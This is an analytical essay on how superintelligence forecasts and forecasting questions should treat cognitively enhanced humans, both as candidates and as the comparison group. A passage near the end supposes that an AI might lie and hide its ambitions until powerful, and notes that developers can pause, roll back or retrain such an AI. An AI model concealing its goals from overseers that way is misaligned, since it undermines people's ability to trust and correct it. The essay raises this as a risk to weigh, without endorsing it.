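# Whether superintelligence forecasts should count enhanced humans

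## What a superintelligence forecast measures

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A superintelligence forecast gives the probability that such a mind will exist by some date, or the date by which it probably will. Most people who use the word "superintelligence" today mean an artificial intelligence (AI). But writers on the subject have long recognised that people could also raise their own intelligence, through drugs, genetic selection, brain implants or AI tools, until some of them far exceeded anyone now alive.

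An enhanced human might count as the superintelligence in a forecast. Enhanced humans might also count among the people an AI has to surpass, in which case every improvement in human ability raises the level the AI must reach. A forecaster who leaves either question open has not fully defined the forecast.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people can answer with a probability, a date or a quantity, and that someone can later settle by looking at what happened. A judge settles it using the resolution criteria, the written conditions for declaring the question true or false. Metaculus, a website that collects its members' predictions, gives extensive advice on writing these criteria in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, most of it meant to prevent later disputes. It advises question writers to define their terms,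 even at the risk of pedantry, and to imagine cases that would fall on the edge of the definition.

The same advice includes a test that Metaculus credits to Phil Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does poorly on this test because governments now seldom declare war and instead speak of police actions or special military operations. A clairvoyant could see all the fighting and still not know whether it counted as war. "Will there be a superintelligence by 2040?" has the same defect. A clairvoyant could observe every machine and every person that year and would still have to ask which of them the question's author had in mind, and whom they were supposed to outdo.

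A question writer who does not specify whether enhanced humans count cannot easily fix the omission later. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, since they could alter details on which people have already based their forecasts. A question that opens in 2026 and looks ahead to 2040 will therefore probably be resolved using its 2026 wording. Metaculus also has a policy of rejecting questions that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. Nobody could compare an AI with the ablest enhanced person alive across nearly every intellectual field in that time. If the writer has not settled whether that person counts, an administrator will have to decide when forecasters already know which decision would favour them.

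### The candidate and the comparator

A claim that something is superintelligent compares a candidate with a comparator. The candidate is the mind or system that might count as superintelligent, and the comparator is the group of humans it must outperform. A full definition also needs a margin (how far ahead the candidate must be) and a range of tasks, but enhanced humans mainly complicate the choice of candidate and comparator.

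In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on its being a machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He compared the machine with the cleverest human, but did not say whether that meant the cleverest human of 1965, the cleverest one living when the machine arrives, or the cleverest one that medicine and engineering might some day produce. He thought the machine was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century, so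 he may have had little reason to expect people to change much before then.

Later writers took up Good's argument and considered a wider range of candidates. The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good at length but listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, only one of which is a computer working by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. He left open what it would be made of, and gave a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as examples.

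Bostrom returned to the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA*, by the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), quotes the book's later definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every area that matters. Bostrom again noted that the definition leaves open how such an intellect might be built. A person with a sufficiently powerful brain implant could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's, which specifies a machine.

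Bostrom's comparator also changed between the two versions, from the best human brains in 1998 to "humans" in 2014. Read literally, the later wording could refer to typical adults, who are much easier to beat at physics or diplomacy than the best physicist or diplomat. Most readers take Bostrom to mean the best people in both versions. But a judge ruling on a question works from the text, and Bostrom doesn't specify in either version whether the humans include enhanced people.

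The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) met this difficulty in *The Singularity* while setting out Good's argument step by step. He used "AI+" for an artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "superintelligence" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He observed that in the near term people with enhanced brains will still count as human, so in one sense they cannot have greater-than-human intelligence, whatever they can do. He therefore made two stipulations. First, he fixed the human baseline at current human standards, an early case of a dated baseline. Second, he counted systems with nonbiological parts in their thinking apparatus, such as brain implants, as artificial. He needed both because, under the first alone, a person with an implant could surpass human standards and still not count as an AI. Under the second alone,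 it would be unclear whether the person's enhanced colleagues had raised the standard to beat.

### What counts as enhancement

Cognitive enhancement, in the sense that matters for a forecast, is any intervention that raises a person's mental performance above what it would otherwise be. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- Drugs, such as stimulants, change the chemistry of the brain for some hours and may improve attention or wakefulness.
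- Genetic selection mainly means embryo selection, in which people having fertility treatment choose among their embryos by genetic scores that partly predict a trait.
- Brain implants are brain-computer interfaces (devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine) that sit inside the skull.
- External tools run from the notebook and the calculator to AI systems that draft, calculate and advise.

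Some philosophers would draw the boundary more tightly. Erler and Müller reserve "enhancement" for technology that takes a person's functioning beyond the normal, or that adds a capability normal people lack. They also describe a common distinction between true enhancements and mere tools. On this view, a calculator is a tool because it gives its user the right product without making the user better at multiplication. They use "intellectual augmentation" more broadly, for anything that improves a person's mental performance or decisions, including such tools. Chalmers is less sure that the mind ends at the skin and skull. He and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1998 for an "extended mind", and Chalmers lists a brain embedded in increasingly sophisticated surroundings among the possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence.

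A question writer does not have to settle that dispute. The judge will need to know whether people in the comparator may use the calculator during the test, and the writer can specify that in one line under either philosophy. The writer should also specify whether the comparator includes people with certain medical treatments. For example, a paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thought has regained an ordinary ability by extraordinary means, and Erler and Müller call such mixed cases therapeutic enhancements.

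The phrase "unenhanced human" is of limited use, because schooling also raises mental performance and nobody proposes to measure AI against people who never learned to read. "Unaided human" is more workable if it means a person working without the tools, drugs or implants that the question lists as excluded, because a judge can check that list.

### IQ points and standard deviations

Researchers often express the effect of an enhancement in IQ points. An IQ test's publisher converts raw scores so that a reference sample of people of about the same age has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

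One standard deviation equals 15 IQ points. A treatment that improves performance by 0.2 standard deviations therefore equals a gain of 3 points, and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A gain of a full standard deviation would move the same person to about the 84th percentile.

IQ scores become unreliable far above the average. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 31,000 scores above 160 and one in 3.5 million above 175, but publishers test far fewer people than that when they set the scale. The Differential Ability Scales, a test battery for children, has a maximum score of 170, but its reference sample of 3,480 probably didn't include a single child above 160. Measurement error also matters nearer the average. In a comparison of three well-known tests, one child scored 90, 95 and 111.

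An IQ score is a rank among people, not an amount of intelligence. Someone who scores 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone who scores 100. If a whole generation gained 15 points and the test's publisher then rescaled scores to a new reference sample, the average would return to 100 even though everyone had become better at the problems. So a forecaster cannot sensibly define superintelligence as an IQ of 300. IQ points can still help estimate how far a given enhancement moves people within the human range, and so how much harder those people would be to outperform.

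### One future under four rules

Suppose in 2040 a woman called Dana has a brain implant and greatly outperforms every other human in nearly every intellectual field. No one else has an enhancement that the forecast question counts. A company has built an AI that greatly outperforms every unenhanced human in the same fields but does not outperform Dana. Everyone accepts the test results. Does a superintelligence exist?

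Under an AI-only rule, only an artificial system can be the candidate, and for this example Dana does not count as one. Under an any-route rule, any mind can be the candidate, including an enhanced human. Under either rule, the comparator can include or exclude enhanced people.

| | Enhanced people left out of the comparator | Enhanced people included in the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-only rule** | Yes: the AI qualifies | No: the AI does not surpass Dana |
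| **Any-route rule** | Yes: the AI and Dana both qualify | Yes, through Dana alone, if she must surpass every *other* human; no, if she must surpass every human |

The facts are the same in all four cells. Under the AI-only rule, if the comparator includes enhanced people, only Dana's implant keeps the AI from qualifying. If surgeons removed the implant, the AI would become a superintelligence without any change to the AI, which seems odd. Leaving enhanced people out is also awkward, because the judge would have to declare the AI far beyond the best humans while Dana was at least its equal.

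If the any-route rule includes enhanced people in the comparator, it must require the candidate to surpass every *other* human. If it required her to surpass every human, it would exclude the enhanced humans it is meant to admit, however able they were, because nobody can outperform herself. Chalmers avoided this problem by fixing his baseline at current standards.

Adding "other" lets Dana qualify as a superintelligence, but only while nobody else matches her. If a second person receives the same implant and performs as well as she does, neither greatly outperforms every other human, and the AI still surpasses neither of them, so there is again no superintelligence. Under this wording, an implant could produce a superintelligence if it succeeded in one person, but not if it succeeded equally in a thousand. An author who wants to count enhanced humans almost certainly does not want that result,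 and can prevent it by comparing candidates with people who lack the enhancement.

The choice of cell also determines who appears to have forecast well. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance of superintelligence by 2040 would score 0.04 if the judge ruled yes and 0.64 if the judge ruled no, even if the world and the forecaster's beliefs about AI were the same in both cases. One result can hardly distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, so serious assessments pool many questions. A ruling that depended on Dana's implant would still be pooled as if it measured how well people predicted the progress of machines.

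## Which minds may count as the superintelligence

A person with a brain implant could count as the superintelligence under a rule that allows any route to it, but not under a rule that allows only AI. Few of the best-known forecasts specify which rule they use, and at least one defines superintelligence under the first rule and then forecasts it under the second, so their dates refer to different events.

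### Vinge's four routes

The clearest early forecast under an any-route rule is Vinge's 1993 essay. It predicted that people would use technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and described four ways this might happen:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with the people using them.
- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that others could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
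- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. But the dates cover all four routes together, so readers can't tell from them when he expected AI alone to arrive. His evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is relevant to the first three routes but hardly to the fourth.

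In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates but now wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. He also argued that the event was likely partly because so many different kinds of project might lead to it. This is a good reason to raise a forecast that counts every route, but a much weaker reason to raise one that counts only AI, since the other routes would then matter only if smarter people or better networks sped up AI research.

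In 1993, Vinge thought that improving people and their tools, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so building on it ought to be easier than working out what human minds are and then making machines that do the same.

This argument has aged badly. It assumed that AI was the harder route because developers would first have to work out how minds function, but they now train systems without doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, complain in *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025) that companies are trying to grow superintelligences nobody can understand.

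Vinge's essay also gives writers of any-route questions a reason to be careful with written tests. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. A question that defined superintelligence by such tests and let people use computers might therefore have resolved yes in 1993. Under an AI-only rule, it would have stayed open, because the computer could not have taken the tests without the person.

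### Bostrom's definition and his forecast

Bostrom's 1998 definition left open what a superintelligence is made of, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and he pointed out that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So even a rule that admits any mind needs a criterion for what counts as a mind. Under Bostrom's definition, Vinge's network of computers and users would qualify only if it became something like a single intellect.

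The forecast in the same paper is only about machines. Bostrom made the case for "superhuman artificial intelligence" within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He also guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to imitate them. None of these estimates helps predict when a drug or a genetic technique will produce a superintelligent person.

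In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of "superintelligence" by 2033 at less than 50 percent, this time leaving out the word "artificial". The context makes it fairly clear that he still meant AI, but anyone who copied his definition and probability into a forecasting question would be pairing a question about superintelligence reached by any route with an estimate for AI alone.

Bostrom's 2014 book surveyed five routes: AI, emulating whole brains on computers, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, summarises his verdicts on the last three. He thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but he considered brain implants an unlikely source of superintelligence. He also thought a large, well-connected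 system of people might become superintelligent, a considerable change from his view in 1998. The book calls this "collective superintelligence", so a forecaster who cites Bostrom's definition should say whether organisations count.

He nevertheless expected machines to go furthest. *Superintelligence 5*, a later guide in the same series, lists his reasons. Electronic components can operate about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A computer can keep growing because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Developers can also copy and edit a digital mind easily. The speed figures compare only components, and a machine with fast components can still be unintelligent. But they suggest that machines have far more room for improvement than brains.

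Bostrom drew the comparison more bluntly in an article for The Conversation the same year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that the ultimate limits of machines far exceed those of a biological brain "however far enhanced". He still thought that enhancing people first might be the most attractive path, because more competent people would then oversee the arrival of superintelligent machines. He accepted that these people would also make the machines arrive sooner, since they would be better at computer science. If Bostrom is right, a question with no deadline will probably resolve yes whether it counts any route to superintelligence or only AI. But enhanced people could make the any-route question resolve first, so a question with a deadline might get a different answer under each rule.

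Any enhanced person may find it difficult to qualify as a superintelligence. In a discussion among readers of *SRG 4*, one reader rewrote Good's definition to describe an "ultraintelligent person", who is better than everyone else at improving people and so starts an intelligence explosion without machines. Another replied that even someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because people have limited time and memory.

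Suppose it normally takes ten years to become a leading expert in a field, and an enhanced woman can do it in one. In a forty-year career she could master forty fields, provided she forgot nothing and each field stopped advancing when she moved on. "Nearly every intellectual field" must include far more than forty. A definition that demands such breadth may therefore exclude almost every enhanced individual in practice, even if it admits them in principle. An AI's owner could avoid this problem by copying the AI and assigning each copy to a different field. The question writer could instead ask whether the candidate would surpass the specialists in any given field after a year of study. That standard is much easier to meet, and it should allow an AI the same year of study.

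### Kurzweil's date for merging with AI

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeats his 2005 forecast that the Singularity will happen around 2045. He means the point at which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to layers of simulated neurons running on remote computers, which he expects to give them millions of times the computing power of an ordinary brain. Readers can easily mistake his forecast for a date for superintelligent AI.

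According to the publisher's summary of the book, AI itself will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. If Kurzweil is right, a question about AI alone would resolve in the 2030s. So would a question that counts any route to superintelligence, because AI would get there before the merged humans did. Only a question restricted to enhanced humans would resolve in about 2045, so quoting 2045 as Kurzweil's date for superintelligence puts it six to fifteen years too late.

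His evidence also supports the AI date better than the merger date. He relies heavily on the falling price of computing, and calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. Cheaper computing helps people build AI, but it is much weaker evidence of when anyone will be able to connect a healthy brain to that computing power safely, which is mainly a problem of medicine and very small-scale engineering.

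### The case for admitting only AI

Some definitions cover only machines, which excludes enhanced humans. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), calls a machine superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either better than all humans by a significant margin or as good as possible. Dana isn't a machine, so the definition doesn't apply to her.

The best practical reason for an AI-only rule is that people can copy an AI. Bostrom (2009) noted in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book, that each copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. The owner of a superintelligent AI can run as many copies as the available computers allow and speed them up by buying faster computers, while a superintelligent person needs sleep and can do only one job at a time. This makes a large difference to anyone using the forecast to choose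 a career or plan for unemployment, because one superintelligent person might make most of the important discoveries of her generation but could not replace a country's accountants.

AI is also a product that a company trains on particular computers and sells access to, so a government can require tests, restrict sales or order the company to switch it off. Legislators considering such rules need to know what AI companies are likely to build. Suppose a forecast gives a 40 percent chance of superintelligence by 2070, and a quarter of that comes from futures in which only enhanced humans qualify. The chance of superintelligent AI is then 30 percent, and legislators who took the forecast to be about AI would overestimate it. The error would be much smaller in a forecast for 2035, because any child selected as an embryo today would still be at school.

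Another argument for the AI-only rule comes from people who want AI development stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone unless researchers first solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They think the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and would often be unable to tell a real solution from a mistaken one. They compare these researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to making gold.

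Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to shut down the AI companies and then make some humans smarter. People a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. After years or decades of research, they might be able to design a safe superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether this would succeed, but they think it deserves far more investment than it gets. They also say it can't run alongside AI development, because the enhanced researchers would not have time to win a race.

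A question that counts superintelligence reached by any route might therefore resolve yes because the remedy, human enhancement, had worked. A reader who saw the probability of superintelligence rise from 20 to 30 percent would not know whether companies were closer to building the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear or biologists were closer to producing the enhanced humans they hope for. That number would be of little use to someone deciding whether to support a ban on AI development.

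The proposed researchers might not be superintelligent, though, which weakens the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares want "modest" enhancement and say the researchers would not need to become vast superintelligences. A person slightly better than von Neumann at mathematics does not greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field. An any-route question would count the remedy together with the danger only if its threshold were low or the enhancement went much further than Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

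An AI-only rule also doesn't completely separate good outcomes from bad ones. If the plan worked, the enhanced researchers would eventually build a superintelligent AI, and an AI-only question with a late enough deadline would resolve yes. Forecasting the danger also requires a question about safety, such as whether a superintelligent AI will exist before its developers can control it.

### The case for admitting any mind

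The superintelligence topic page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, says that a superintelligence could be either a machine or a biological entity produced by modifying humans. Including both makes sense if what matters is how a much greater intelligence affects everyone else. For example, a rival general who outwits an army does the same damage whether the general is a machine or an enhanced human.

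Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, partly because the new minds would create still more intelligent ones. In principle, this could happen without AI. In *Biointelligence explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce describes "biohackers" who rewrite their own genes, become better at genetic engineering, and then rewrite them again. This would be much slower than the AI version if each round required a new generation of children. But a slow explosion could still leave unmodified people far behind, and a forecasting question limited to AI would not count it.

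Enhanced humans might also be dangerous. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer path, but he came to think that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a being built from scratch might be kinder. In his 2010 talk he was somewhat more hopeful about gradual amplification, but still did not think a sudden, extreme version would be especially safe.

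Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about enhanced people. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and that the smartest humans share the basic social motives of other people. An AI might have none of these, even if its developers had trained it to sound friendly. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, and they propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in institutions with good incentives.

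There is a serious case that enhanced people would be harder to make safe than AI. Humans are known to lie, hide their ambitions until they are powerful enough to act on them, and change when they gain power. A developer who suspects an AI of doing the same can pause it, return to an earlier version, retrain it, or run different tests on thousands of copies. Nobody can do this to a person, and most of it would be monstrous if they could. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so the trustworthiness of one would be weak evidence about the next. But the ease of copying that helps developers test an AI would also let a dangerous one spread quickly, while genetically enhanced children would take decades to grow up, which would give everyone else time to see what they were like.

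The disagreement depends largely on how far the enhancement goes. A person slightly more intelligent than von Neumann would probably still have recognisably human motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to find that reassuring. But an enhanced person could count as a superintelligence only by greatly exceeding the best humans in nearly every field, and nobody has any experience of such a person. Because the reassurance applies best to milder enhancement, it is a poor reason for excluding people who meet that standard.

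If the question is whether any mind will come to outclass ordinary humans, a forecast should count superintelligence reached by any route, including human enhancement. A government might ask this when considering whether its citizens will keep control of their institutions over the next century. But to act on the answer, it would need to know which kind of mind to expect. It could respond to dangerous AI by restricting the computers that companies use for training, and to an enhanced elite by widening access to the enhancement or limiting what fertility clinics offer.

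An any-route forecast is also of little use to a philanthropist choosing between research on AI safety and research on human enhancement. It could stay at 40 percent while the likely source of superintelligence shifted entirely from AI to enhanced humans. For most decisions, it is better to ask separate questions about AI and enhanced humans. A forecaster can combine the two answers into an any-route probability by allowing for the chance that both happen, but can't recover the separate probabilities from the combined one.

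### Emulated brains

Asking separate questions about AI and enhanced humans still requires a boundary between them, and the hardest case is an emulated brain. To make one, researchers would scan a human brain in great detail, use the scans to build a computer model of its structure, and run the model. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the guide to the relevant part of Bostrom's 2014 book, the technology needed seems attainable through steady improvement by very roughly the middle of the century. A good enough copy would have the original person's memories and personality.

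Bostrom argued in a 2005 postscript to his earlier paper that an emulation on a fast computer would be "weakly superintelligent". It would begin with the same abilities as the original brain but use them faster. Vinge similarly distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, and doubted that speed is enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. An emulation of an ordinary person might likewise fail to solve problems that only an Einstein can solve. But an emulation of an outstanding scientist, running a thousand times faster than a brain, would experience a thousand years of study every calendar year. It could master far more fields than any enhanced person with an ordinary lifespan, and might well meet the full definition of superintelligence.

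Researchers have not classified emulations consistently. Bostrom placed them at one end of the range of approaches to AI in a 2009 essay, but discussed them as a separate route in his 2014 book. A survey he ran with Müller included emulation among the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents drawn from the 100 most cited AI authors chose it, but 46 percent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

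A question writer could decide which candidates are artificial by asking what they think with or where they came from. The answers differ for some of the candidates already discussed:

| Candidate | Thinks entirely on computers | Thinks at least partly with nonbiological parts | Was never a born human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emulated brain | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Person with a brain implant, such as Dana | No | Yes | No |
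| Genetically selected person | No | No | No |
| Cultured brain tissue | No | No | Yes |

Chalmers's stipulation corresponds to the middle column and would make Dana an AI. This suited his argument but would surprise most people who bet on an AI-only question. The last column depends on whether an emulation is the person whose brain was scanned. Philosophers have not solved this problem of personal identity, and a forecasting judge can't be expected to.

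The first column is the best choice for most AI-only questions because it is the easiest to check and fits the reasons for having an AI-only rule. A company could copy an emulation and speed it up like any other program, and a regulator could find the computers it was running on. The main objection is that an emulation might deserve the rights of a person, in which case a government could not treat it as a product or simply order someone to switch it off. But a government facing a million fast copies of one scientist would still want its AI forecast to have included them.

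Bostrom's article for The Conversation gives another reason to include emulations. He expected crude emulations, which would produce a distorted, roughly human mind, to come before perfect ones. He thought the research would probably help others even earlier to build AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. If he is right, there will be a long series of systems between ordinary AI and a faithful copy of someone's brain. A rule that excluded emulations would require the judge to decide how closely a program had to resemble a particular human before it stopped being an AI.

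## Which humans the AI must surpass

An AI that is "better than humans" could be better than a typical adult, the leading specialist in each field, or a laboratory of specialists. The humans could be those of a stated year or those alive when a judge rules on the question, and their enhancements might or might not count. Most published definitions specify only one or two of these points.

### Typical adults, top specialists and teams

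Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with a person's range of abilities, often compare the AI with a fairly ordinary human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale in 2023. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, an AI at the lowest level matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and one at the highest level outperforms 100 percent of skilled people.

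The humans AI is compared with can vary even within one questionnaire. In 2016, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, which Alexander lists in *Through a Glass Darkly*. These included playing an unfamiliar game as well as a novice, translating as well as a fluent amateur, and folding laundry as well as the best humans.

This choice determines how much a few enhanced people matter. Suppose surgeons give brain implants to 50 randomly chosen members of a profession of 1,000, and all 50 then outperform everyone else. The best performance in the profession may rise a great deal, depending on how much the implants add. The 90th percentile rises only modestly however powerful they are, because the person in 100th place is now the 50th best of the 950 without implants. If ability follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile rises by about a third of a standard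 deviation, or 5 IQ points, and the median by only about 1 point. A single person like Dana can therefore put the top standard out of an AI's reach while hardly affecting the other two. Superintelligence forecasts normally use the top standard, so enhancement affects them most.

Teams are harder to beat than individuals. No one person can design and build a particle accelerator, so an AI could outperform each living physicist and still do less than a large laboratory. Bostrom's early definition excluded companies and the scientific community as candidates for superintelligence, but a question writer could still compare an AI with them. If the writer mentions only "humans", the judge will have to decide whether a task that takes 3,000 people is something humans can do.

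### The Metaculus question on superintelligent AI

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a Metaculus question by casens, is about the delay between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. It opened on 30 December 2021 and closes in 2150. "Weak AGI" means the AI described in a separate Metaculus question, which can pass the SAT (an American university admissions test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and convince judges in conversation that it is human.

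To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as "the best humans in their domain". Examples include top-level professional sport, cooking and serving food, psychotherapy, original art, software design, and scientific insights that could have won a Nobel prize in 2021. The AI may do these tasks itself or design other systems to do them, so the same system need not both play football and perform brain surgery.

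This definition is easier to meet than the usual one because the AI only has to equal the best humans, whereas Good and Bostrom required it to far surpass them. But it is also harder to meet because it covers physical work as well as intellectual fields. An AI that surpassed every scientist would still not meet it if it could not produce a robot that played football as well as the best professionals.

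The definition also allows time for learning. An AI qualifies if it can do any given task or learn to do it in less than seven days, with internet access and resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether an AI that has never tried dentistry can do it. The allowance also lets the AI use the latest resources while the human standard stays fixed at 2021, which is reasonable in a question about how far AI has progressed.

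Forecasters expect the delay to be fairly short. The median on casens's question fell from 42.2 months in November 2024, with 283 forecasters, to 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in mid-2026, the latest available figure, with 357 forecasters. The middle half of the mid-2026 forecast runs from 8.45 to 117 months.

These figures are too rough for a difference of a few months to mean much. In the same listing, Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, and adding 28.1 months puts superintelligence at about January 2030. It gave November 2030 for a stronger kind of general AI, which must answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. An AI that matched the best humans at everything could do all of that, so superintelligence should not arrive ten months earlier. The mismatch may arise because medians don't add up exactly and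 different people answer each question.

### What the 2021 date covers

The 2021 cutoff excludes abilities that people have only because of later enhancement. If a drug invented in 2032 lets mathematicians prove theorems that nobody could have proved in 2021, an AI doesn't have to match them. The cutoff also excludes work that people can do only with AI models released after 2021, and the adult achievements of someone whose parents selected her as an embryo in 2020, because she was still a baby in 2021.

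A baseline dated to 2021 still includes the aids that contributed to what humans could do that year. People drank coffee, took prescription stimulants, and wrote software with the help of search engines. A few paralysed patients typed through experimental brain implants. Biologists could download AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Including these aids makes little difference for tools that the AI can also use, such as AlphaFold, but it matters more for drugs, which can't help the AI.

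The wording also dates the tasks to 2021 without dating the phrase about the best humans. Proving theorems was a task in 2021 and will still be one in 2040, when the best person at it might have an implant. A judge could read the definition as a fixed list of tasks on which the AI must equal whoever is best at the time. The mention of 2021 Nobel prizes suggests that casens meant to fix the level of performance too, but a few more words would have made this certain.

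The method of judging could also bring later humans back into the comparison, because the question relies on "widespread media and historical consensus" about when superintelligent AI arrived. Journalists in 2040 will probably define superintelligence by the standards of their time. If they live among enhanced people who can keep up with the best AI, they may not call it superintelligent, even if it passed the 2021 standard years before.

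### A $10,000 bet on the same definition

In January 2025, Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* offered a bet that used this definition. Grilo would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if the Metaculus question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and would receive the same amount if it had not resolved by then. The 2021 date helps whoever bets on AI, because programmers and scientists can't raise the standard by working with newer models.

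Readers were more worried about how the bet would be judged. One objected that a ruling by media consensus would not require any job to be automated. Grilo replied that the definition strongly suggests full automation. In the comments, another reader pointed out that the Metaculus question measures the time between two events. If nobody can agree when weak AGI arrived, the question may have no clear answer even after superintelligent AI exists. Grilo answered that no money would change hands in that case, and that ambiguity would reduce the bet's expected value for both sides.

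That reply underestimates the problem, because the ambiguity mostly hurts whoever bets on superintelligence. Suppose someone sees a 60 percent chance of winning $10,000 because superintelligent AI arrives in time, and a 40 percent chance of losing $10,000. The bet is then worth $2,000 on average to that person. If a quarter of the winning cases end in an ambiguous ruling, the value drops to $500. Grilo still wins whenever the AI fails to appear, since the question then stays open. People who expected superintelligence soon could thus reasonably have refused the bet without doubting their forecasts, although Grilo suspected that most didn't really believe them.

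### Definitions in expert surveys

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the future of AI, in the largest survey of the field's researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" applies only to the machines, so the definition rules out human help for them but doesn't limit the drugs, tools or implants the workers may use. It also doesn't specify which year's human performance the machines must surpass.

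The price condition also becomes unclear if some workers are enhanced. Workers with expensive implants might do the best work, while unenhanced people remain the cheapest to hire. The definition doesn't specify whether the machine must beat each worker on both quality and price or only offer better value than people generally do.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the main group of respondents received a definition requiring machines collectively to perform more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". Using the median makes a few enhanced people almost irrelevant, but if most people in an occupation took an effective new drug, the standard would rise. The abstract suggests a baseline fixed at the time of the survey, because it describes machines that can do almost every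 task humans can do "currently", but that word does not appear in the definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the clearest date for the human standard. It surveyed a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026. In its definition, the AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, "based on 2025 performance". This applied to at least 90 percent of the professionals' useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition therefore fixes both the tasks and the level of performance. However, many professionals already used AI at work in 2025, so the standard includes some of AI's help to them. A footnote also describes the standard as "top human performance", with no year. That would be a much higher standard,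 and a single enhanced person could raise it.

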